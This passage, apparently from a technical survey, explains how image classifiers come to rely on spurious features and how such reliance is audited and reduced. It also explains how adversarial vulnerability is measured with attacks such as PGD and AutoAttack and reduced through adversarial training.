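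For errors caused by spurious correlations, however, the much simpler method of sorting images by correct and predicted label worked better than Domino's clustering. This makes sense because, when a classifier relies on a cue, images wrongly assigned to a class tend to contain the cue and missed members of the class tend to lack it.

*FACTS* (2023) first strengthens the classifier's reliance on the correlation, so that images that conflict with it stand out more, and then groups the images. In a dataset where birds usually appeared on grass, it found the groups "bird in water" and "bird at sunset". Its conflicting groups were easier to identify by their low accuracy than Domino's were.

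More recent methods reduce the need for labels. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) looks for images whose internal features lie far from their class average, such as a purple circle in a class of mostly red circles. If the spurious feature is strong enough, these images should belong to the conflicting group, though an image can also be unusual for other reasons.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for unexpected associations in vision-language models. For the concept "person" in one dataset, its suggestions included "smiling", "young girl" and "white shirt". Two of the methods it is compared with require datasets with labels for subtypes within a class.

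### Gradient probes on concepts

Vitry and colleagues use the difference between the two kinds of error to search inside a finished classifier. Their method needs images with correct class labels, but nobody has to label backgrounds or other suspected features. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Cut patches from images that the classifier assigned to the class, and record how the network's last hidden layer responds to them.
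2. Break these responses down into a small number of concepts, ten in the tests on photographs, that can only add to one another. Each concept comes with the patches that activate it most.
3. Take the images that the classifier wrongly assigned to the class and those of the class that it missed. For each one, calculate the change in the layer's response that would most directly correct the error.
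4. Check which concepts this correction switches on or off.

For the class "waterbird", the correction may switch on the concept "sea" when the classifier missed a waterbird on land, and switch it off when the classifier mistook a landbird on water for a waterbird. A concept for the bird's own features should change less consistently.

The bias score of a concept is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{\text{missed}} + E_{\text{wrong}})$$

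*E*<sub>missed</sub> is the share of missed images in which the correction switches the concept on, minus the share in which the correction switches it off. *E*<sub>wrong</sub> is the share of images wrongly assigned to the class in which the correction switches the concept off, minus the share in which the correction switches it on. A concept with values of 0.7 and 0.6 would score 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues chose.

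On Waterbirds, background made up an average of more than 80% of the patches for concepts above the threshold. On CelebA, the concepts matched gender only weakly. Many seemed to capture the shape and length of hair, which are partly related to gender.

The researchers removed the concepts from the classifier's internal responses to check whether the concepts affected its answers. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. This is good evidence that the method had found something the classifier relied on. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the results of random removal varied too much for a clear comparison.

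The method worked even though the audit images had the same bias as the training images. However, it needs enough errors to study, so auditing an accurate classifier may require deliberately difficult images. False alarms are also possible, because the threshold is 0.55 and Vitry and colleagues report only that no concept in an unbiased network scored above 0.7 in a test with coloured digits. Some concepts could therefore have scored above the threshold.

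### What an audit cannot certify

Two audits of the same dataset can find different spurious features. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* approach found 630 spurious features in 357 classes when applied to all of ImageNet, almost twice as many as their own stricter search. Yet it missed the bird feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus plants that their search found. Singla and Feizi's network also relied on these features, but the five neurons inspected for each class did not reveal them.

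An audit that finds one problem may still have missed others. If a classifier had five independent weaknesses and a search had a 36% chance of finding each, as in the Domino tests, it would find all five 0.6% of the time and miss all five 11% of the time. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give developers a false sense of security, and recommend also testing on accurately labelled, representative images.

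Testing a known feature can put a limit on how often it changes the classifier's answers. If adding a hospital tag to 300 randomly chosen X-rays never changes the answer, an auditor can be 95% confident that the tag would change fewer than 1% of answers on X-rays from the same source. Auditors can't calculate such a limit for features that nobody has thought to test.

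## How can reliance on a spurious feature be reduced?

A developer who knows that a classifier relies on the background can collect photographs that break the link between background and label, but this is often expensive. Most methods instead give more influence during training to images already in the dataset that conflict with the spurious correlation. Many of these methods require group labels, which record the spurious feature of each image as well as its class.

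### Balancing the groups

The simplest approach is to make every group count equally in training. Subsampling discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Reweighting keeps every image but gives more weight to the loss on images from smaller groups. On Waterbirds, subsampling leaves 56 images in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795. Reweighting counts each image of a waterbird on land about 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land.

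In the cow and camel example, balancing makes the background match the animal in only half of the images, so the background's log-odds weight falls from 2.94 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The shape keeps its weight of 2.20, so the best strategy is to use the shape and ignore the background.

Sagawa and colleagues tested a form of balancing that draws training images from each group with equal probability. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. (The starting figures are higher than those given earlier because the researchers searched a wider range of training settings.)

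Reweighting has little effect if a network fits every training image perfectly, because each loss is then close to zero, even when multiplied by 62. Reweighting therefore works well only with regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training images.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

The smallest group is not always the hardest to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) weights each group by its current loss instead of its size, with the goal of minimising the worst-group loss. Other researchers proposed the method before Sagawa and colleagues studied it in large neural networks and developed a new training algorithm for it.

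Training alternates between two steps. One updates the weight *q*<sub>*g*</sub> of each group:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Here *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the group's average loss and η is a step size. This step multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss, then divides the results by their total so that the weights add up to 1. The other step adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

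Suppose two groups have equal weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. The update multiplies the weights by e<sup>0.2</sup> and e<sup>1.0</sup>, which gives 0.61 and 1.36. Dividing by their total of 1.97 gives new weights of 0.31 and 0.69. Another update would give 0.17 and 0.83 if the losses stayed the same, but the higher loss should fall because the network now learns mostly from that group. The weights stop changing when the two losses are equal.

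An earlier algorithm trained on only the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their algorithm makes gradual updates instead, which add less than 5% to the training time.

Fixed weights cannot always match group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but any fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. In a sentence-comparison task, drawing equally from each group gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for standard training and 77.7% for group DRO.

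Group DRO needs regularisation too, for the same reason as reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds: a much stronger penalty on large parameters, and stopping training early. These are the worst-group accuracies on test images:

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
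| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation improved the results of group DRO but worsened those of standard training. A regularised network cannot fit every training image, and under standard training its errors fall mainly in the small groups because these hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO shifts the errors towards groups where the network is more accurate.

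Small groups are also easier to overfit. With the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

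### Training again on the first model's errors

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this in *Just Train Twice*. Their method, JTT, uses the tendency of networks to learn the background before the bird:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong, called the error set.
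3. Train a second network on all the images, repeating each image in the error set many times.

If *E* is the error set and λ is the number of repetitions, the second network minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x,y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x,y)$$

In words: add up the losses on all training images, counting each image in the error set λ times.

On Waterbirds, the error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These images made up about 19% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. But about half of the error set were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassified them because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT therefore seems to correct for the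 shortage of waterbirds as well as the correlation between bird type and background.

The mix of groups in the error set mattered much more than the particular images. Replacing each image with a random one from the same group reduced worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Keeping the error set fixed also seems to matter. A related method, which repeatedly selects the images with the highest current loss, reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds. The share of selected images showing waterbirds on land varied between 1% and 10% during training, so the network was not corrected consistently.

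### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, replaces only the last layer of a network trained in the standard way. This layer combines the network's internal features into a score for each class. The new layer is trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. To use more of the available images, the researchers trained the layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the resulting weights. They also applied a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, so that the new layer can drop irrelevant features.

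Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The earlier layers didn't change, so they must already have contained the information needed to recognise the birds and hair colours. The original last layer had given this information too little weight. This agrees with the test described earlier, in which networks recognised birds well against a plain grey background.

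On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose that in an image of a waterbird on land, the bird contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and the background contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird". If the new last layer reduces the background's contribution to −0.6, the total becomes +1.4 and the network classifies the image correctly.

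The balanced images should be held out from the original training set, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out images worked significantly better than training images. This is probably because the network has already fitted its training images, so its features for a training image of a waterbird on land may differ from those for a new one.

The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so some of their bird features probably came from there. However, Kirichenko and colleagues obtained similar results on other datasets without this pretraining.

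They also tested the method on ImageNet-9, the dataset for measuring reliance on backgrounds. A ResNet50 with a new last layer trained on ordinary photographs classified 92% of objects correctly on a black background, but only 86% on random backgrounds. Retraining that layer on images with random backgrounds significantly improved accuracy on both black and random backgrounds. Accuracy also improved on objects pasted onto paintings, which the training images did not include. When they retrained the layer on a mixture of random-background images and ordinary photographs, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly.

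Earlier layers also contribute to the problem, though. Retraining only the last layer on images restyled to look like paintings raised the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, while Geirhos and colleagues reached 81% by training the entire network on such images.

### Comparing the methods

The results below for balanced sampling come from Sagawa and colleagues, those for JTT from Liu and colleagues, and the rest from Kirichenko and colleagues. "Tuning" means choosing settings such as the length of training. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

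| Method | Group labels for training | Group labels for tuning | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | No | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Balanced sampling | Yes | Yes | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Subsampling | Yes | Yes | not given | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
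| JTT | No | Yes | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Only for a small balanced set | Yes | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

All the methods greatly improve worst-group accuracy. Where reported, average accuracy is about two to seven points lower than with standard training. Some loss is expected, because the background is a useful cue when most test images are aligned.

The more elaborate methods are only slightly better than simple balancing. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared balancing with the leading methods and found that it was about as accurate, trained faster and needed no additional settings. In the table, group DRO is 2.3 points ahead of subsampling on Waterbirds and 3.3 points ahead on CelebA. Differences of this size are hard to interpret when the figures come from different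 research teams, since even standard training has given very different results on Waterbirds. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) attributes part of the problem to inconsistent terminology, which leads researchers to develop similar methods without comparing them.

Idrissi and colleagues also concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. Liu and colleagues' results support this. When they tuned JTT for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The worst-group accuracy of a similar method, Learning from Failure, fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds. Tuning for average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker regularisation, which can let the first network fit the conflicting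 images too, leaving few of them in the error set.

Tuning takes few group labels. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on only 119 labelled images, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But someone has to know what the spurious feature is before labelling any images. Kirichenko and colleagues add that a developer who has group labels should use them to train the last layer as well as to tune the settings.

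### Methods that need no group labels

Several recent methods aim to do without group labels even for tuning. One of them, CHORD, comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. It keeps the idea of retraining the last layer but tries to find the conflicting images automatically. It uses the internal features of several other networks, such as CLIP, because a spurious feature that is hard to isolate in one network may stand out in another. It works as follows:

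1. In each network's features, find the images that are closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own. These outliers may be conflicting images.
2. Return to the original network and scale down the features that distinguish the outliers from the rest of their class.
3. Keep the images that were outliers in the original network too and are now closest to the average of their correct class. If removing the difference corrects an image, the difference was probably misleading.
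4. Give each remaining image a weight based on the evidence from all the networks, and retrain the last layer on equal numbers of these images and ordinary ones.

CHORD reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA, slightly above the best results in the table. On a chest X-ray dataset, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% but lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.6%. Group DRO, which had group labels, reached 74.5% in the worst group.

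In a control experiment, replacing the outliers from the other networks with randomly chosen images lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 89.1% to 75.3%, which suggests that those networks contribute real information.

The researchers list CHORD as using no group labels for training or tuning. They used the network from the end of training rather than choosing the best version along the way. But CHORD trains its last layer on the validation images, which in Waterbirds include a much larger share of conflicting images than the training set does. It may therefore benefit from more balanced data than a developer with only biased data would have.

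In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) instead select a small part of the training data and use standard training on it. To choose the images, they first train a network with extra weight on the images it already classifies best, which makes it rely heavily on the spurious feature. They then train a second network to add what the first one lacks, which pushes the second towards the core feature. An image's average loss in the first network indicates how well the spurious feature predicts its label, and its average loss in the second indicates how hard its core feature is to learn.

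Fazla and Hashemi's method selects images that were difficult for the first network, since these are probably conflicting. It fills the rest of the selection with images that cover a range of difficulty for the second network. Training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 62.2% for a random 10%. They report that the method uses no group labels for training or tuning.

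Waterbirds suits this approach well because a tenth of its training set, about 480 images, has room for all 240 conflicting images and the same number of aligned ones. But the method also did well on three other datasets. On one of these, made up of pictures of cars in urban and rural settings, it reached 84.3%, compared with 66.0% for standard training with balanced classes on the full dataset.

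Simply choosing difficult images is much less reliable. In Fazla and Hashemi's tests, choosing images by a common measure of difficulty gave 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 28.5% on the car dataset. Dharmasiri and colleagues had found a similar problem across ten datasets. They measured a dataset's bias as the ratio of a spurious feature's frequency in one class to its frequency in the whole dataset. A ratio of 1 means no link, and the ratio for water backgrounds and waterbirds in the Waterbirds training data is about 3.7. Choosing difficult images sometimes lowered the bias, but classifiers trained on less biased selections were not reliably more robust.

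Other label-free methods have achieved much less. Gowda and colleagues inserted part of a language model into an image classifier, hoping that the concepts the language model had learned would make the classifier rely less on superficial cues. Accuracy on images of waterbirds on land rose only from 12.5% to 20.2%.

Claims that a method needs no group labels also require checking. CHORD's comparison lists an earlier method, Correct-n-Contrast, as needing no group labels for tuning, but Kirichenko and colleagues list it as needing them, as do Fazla and Hashemi. Even if a method is tuned without group labels, researchers judge its design by worst-group accuracy on a few well-known datasets, so its default settings may suit those datasets better than a new one.

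Training data alone cannot in general show which features are spurious (*Peel, Don't Whack*, 2026), so label-free methods rely on assumptions, such as that networks learn spurious features first. This is true of the backgrounds in Waterbirds. But if the core feature were easier to learn, the first network would mostly misclassify unclear or mislabelled pictures, and training harder on those would not help.

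### Features that predict equally well everywhere

A developer may not know which feature is spurious but may know where each image came from. Invariant learning uses this information to look for features that predict the label equally well in all environments, such as different hospitals or camera sites.

Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs from one region and 80% from another, while the shape matches it in 90% from both. The background's log-odds weight is 2.94 in the first region and 1.39 in the second, but the shape's is 2.20 in both. A classifier restricted to features with stable weights would have to use the shape. Invariant risk minimisation, a method from 2019, applies this idea to networks by looking for internal features for which the same last layer is best in every environment (here, each region).

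In practice, methods designed to work on images from new sources have brought disappointing gains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including invariant learning and other such methods, on seven collections of images, each drawn from several sources. Carefully implemented standard training did as well as the best of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose between trained models, since developers have no images from the new source to guide them.

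Their tests covered many differences between sources, so they do not show that invariant learning fails whenever the problem is a spurious feature. But a later method that infers the environments from a network's errors has had only modest success on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi list its worst-group accuracy as 77.2%, compared with the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for standard training.

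Invariant learning cannot exclude a spurious feature that is equally predictive in every available environment. At any hospital, patients with a collapsed lung often have chest tubes, so a network could rely on the tubes and still meet the invariance requirement.

### Side effects of removing a cue

Images often contain several spurious features, and making a classifier rely less on one can make it rely more on another. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, a 2023 study named this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

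Suppose a fence is a third cue in the cow and camel example, because cows usually stand near one and camels don't, and it points to the correct animal 92% of the time. Its log-odds weight is 2.44, between the background's 2.94 and the shape's 2.20. With these weights, any two cues that agree outweigh the third. If the developer balances the data by background only, the background's weight falls to zero. The fence then determines every answer because it outweighs the shape.

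| Photographs | Accuracy before balancing | Accuracy after balancing by background |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | 82.8% | 92% |
| Misleading fence | 85.5% | 0% |

A developer who checked only the background would conclude that balancing had worked. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* identifies this limitation in the usual tests, which check whether a classifier avoids known spurious features but not whether it uses meaningful ones. Editing images has the same limitation. Developers can use image generators to replace backgrounds or remove watermarks, but each set of edits covers only some of the spurious features in real data.

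Removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even in a balanced dataset, where each label appears equally often with each spurious feature. Khani and Liang (2020) show this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* for linear models with more parameters than training examples. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly in such a model, so removing a feature changes which set the model learns and how it treats new examples.

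Removing a spurious feature can increase a model's error on some inputs, as a small example shows. Suppose the correct output is the sum of two core features, and a spurious feature equals the same sum. The second core feature is always 0 in the training data, so the model can't learn its importance directly. Without the spurious feature, the model gives the first core feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. On a new example where the first is 0 and the second is 1, it predicts 0 instead of 1. If the model keeps the spurious feature and training favors small weights, it splits the weight equally between that feature and the first core feature. It then predicts 0.5, which halves the error.

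In a population where the spurious feature no longer equals the sum, keeping it could instead do harm, so the effect of removing it depends on the group. Khani and Liang found that removal can also make a model more susceptible to other spurious features. They propose a form of self-training, which uses a model's own predictions to label additional unlabelled data, and show that it can remove a spurious feature without reducing overall accuracy. Their experiments on CelebA and a collection of online comments indicate that the results also hold for nonlinear models.

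## How is adversarial vulnerability measured and reduced?

Researchers measure adversarial vulnerability by attacking a classifier and counting the images it still classifies correctly. A weak attack can make a useless defence look effective because it misses errors that a stronger attack would find. This has happened often, so researchers now judge a defence partly by how hard people have tried to break it.

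### Projected gradient descent

An attacker who knows a network's parameters can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and how quickly. The fast gradient sign method, an attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the maximum amount allowed in the direction that raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on a linear classifier. But a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step can miss the alteration that raises the loss most.

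Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one. For an L-infinity budget, each step is

$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta^{t-1},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

In words: move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then bring any value that has moved by more than ε back to the limit. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

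Suppose the budget is eight brightness steps, α is two, and the attack's random starting change makes one pixel value three steps brighter. If the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter pixel, the change grows to five steps, then seven, then nine, which the projection cuts back to eight. If the gradient then reverses because other pixels have changed, the next update reduces the change to six.

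PGD can get stuck at a change that is worse than similar changes but not the worst overall. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The restarts ended at clearly different changes, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that rare, much worse changes could still exist where such attacks are unlikely to find them.

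### Defences that hide gradients

PGD fails if the gradient contains no useful information, even when harmful alterations are easy to find by other means. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in. A slightly larger change can still push many pixels over a rounding threshold and change the classification. Other defences hide the gradient by altering the image at random before each classification, or by passing it through so many layers of calculation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing.

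Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* how an attacker can get around defences that hide the gradient. If a defence includes a rounding step, the attacker runs the real defence but calculates the gradient as if that step left the image unchanged. If a defence alters the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

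Testers can check for signs of hidden gradients. An attacker who can see the network's parameters should do at least as well as one who can't, so if an attack that uses no gradients succeeds more often than PGD, this suggests that the gradients are hidden. *Auto-ART* (2026), a system for automated robustness testing, compares the two success rates before the main test and examines a classifier more closely if they differ by more than 15 percentage points.

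### AutoAttack

Even without hidden gradients, the result of a PGD test depends on the number of steps, their size and the loss that the attack tries to raise. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident, and a computer may round a very small gradient to zero. A developer could therefore make a network look robust by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which makes it more confident without changing its answers. Numerical precision matters for a similar reason, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks are much stronger with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones.

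Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove these choices. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other using a loss that does not change when the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

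An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. If two attacks each cause errors on 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same, together they cause errors on 50. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%, although each attack alone would have given 60%.

AutoAttack became the standard test partly because it exposed many inflated results. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public ranking of the same name, a large study found that AutoAttack lowered almost all the scores originally reported for defences. In a late 2020 edition of the ranking, four published defences scored between 0.00% and 1.35% on CIFAR-10, hardly better than the 0.00% of an ordinary network.

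PGD also gives higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack for genuinely robust networks, by varying amounts. The table compares the robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues first reported for their network with the later RobustBench figure. The other rows come from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which tests a form of adversarial training that takes less computation, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

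| Network | Test images and budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46% | 44.0% |
| Network trained with a cheap one-step attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.3% | 42.4% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.2% | 49.7% |

The first row fits the conjecture that other attacks would do little better than PGD. The second row shows that PGD can be much less reliable for networks trained in other ways. A developer who compared the first two networks using PGD alone would have chosen the one that scored lower under AutoAttack.

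Any attack's score, including AutoAttack's, is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss changes that would fool the network. For the leading adversarially trained networks, other known attacks have barely lowered AutoAttack's scores. In the 2020 ranking, *RobustBench* lists five networks for which another attack gave a lower score, by 0.01 to 0.06 points. AutoAttack is less dependable for unusual defences, because it runs the same procedure every time, while a real attacker would adapt to the defence. *RobustBench* therefore invites researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences.

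AutoAttack can be too strong to show differences in robustness between networks without adversarial training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, it reduced nearly all such networks to below 10% accuracy, so the paper used weaker attacks for its main results.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the parameters that minimise the adversarial loss, so it has one optimisation problem inside another. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, the two alternate:

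1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it is now.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

The attack has to run again at every training step because each update to the network changes which alterations cause it to misclassify an image. A network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to classify those correctly and still be vulnerable to new ones.

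Mądry and colleagues point out that if a network's adversarial loss on an image is very low, no permitted change to that image will fool it, whatever the attack method. But PGD only estimates the highest loss that a permitted change can cause, so a low loss during training doesn't guarantee that the network is safe. They also found that networks need to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

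### The cost in computing

Standard training calculates one gradient for each batch of images, and adversarial training with a ten-step attack adds ten more. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step then takes about nine times as much computation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite an overall training time 3 to 30 times that of an ordinary network.

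Adversarial training takes less computation with a one-step attack, but this can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the fast gradient sign method had a robust accuracy of 61.6% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. At 8/255, their robust accuracy was 0.00%, although they still classified 84.9% of ordinary images correctly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to withstand the one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. Developers would not notice this if they tested the network only with the attack they had trained it on.

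Adversarial training can also be made faster by using each gradient calculation to update both the attack and the model's parameters. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared this method, called free adversarial training, with training on ten-step PGD attacks. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.2% with free training and 47.0% with PGD training. At 16/255, it was 0.00% with free training and 22.3% with PGD training.

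Wang, Li and colleagues had more success with a two-stage method. They first train a network for a long time on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack. On ImageNet, shrinking the images from 224 to 112 pixels across during the first stage cut the computation by 75%, while robust accuracy under PGD fell only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

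### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images. In the suite of ImageNet networks that Moayeri and colleagues used, a ResNet50's accuracy on these images fell from 75.8% to 63.9% when it was trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255. One would expect this drop if the network had given up fragile patterns that help it classify ordinary images.

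Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design to see how common such losses are. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, both for L-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it was 17.5 points. Only two robust networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones they were compared with, each by about 0.4 points.

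These averages are approximate. For about half of the networks, Bunzel had no figure for an ordinary network of exactly the same design. When he left those out, the CIFAR-100 loss fell to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 loss rose slightly. On ImageNet he had exact matches, but some of their scores came from older training methods. Better methods now exist for ordinary networks, so the true loss there may be larger.

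Robust networks have become more accurate on unaltered images. Among the ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison, average accuracy on these images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

### The best scores in 2026

The table shows the highest robust accuracies that Bunzel found on RobustBench in July 2026, all from networks by Amini and colleagues. It then gives a higher ImageNet result from Wang, Li and colleagues. All the scores were measured against AutoAttack.

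| Test images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet, best on RobustBench | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues | L-infinity, 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% |

All these results date from 2024. The ranking could be missing later progress, as it left out the best ImageNet result here. On CIFAR-10, attacked images that no longer match their labels also limit the highest possible scores.

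The ImageNet record comes from a network with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion captioned web images. Almost all the ImageNet networks on RobustBench were trained only on ImageNet, so the nine-point difference probably reflects the scale of training more than a better defence. The record network still misclassifies 29% of attacked images at a budget of four brightness steps, and its accuracy on unattacked images is seven points below the best ordinary classifier's 91.0%.

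### Robust vision-language encoders

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's numbers with those of captions such as "a photo of a cow" and chooses the closest. Many systems that answer questions about images use CLIP's image encoder, so an attack that causes errors in the encoder's output can make those systems give wrong answers too.

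Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, briefly train an existing CLIP model further on attacked ImageNet pictures. TeCoA trains the encoder to match each attacked picture with the right caption. FARE, which needs no labels, trains the encoder to produce nearly the same output for an attacked picture as the original encoder did for the unaltered one.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained their model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on more than a billion web images. During training, the attacker altered each picture to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to match it with its own caption. The table shows results on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed from varied angles. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

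| Encoder | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked | ObjectNet, ordinary | ObjectNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

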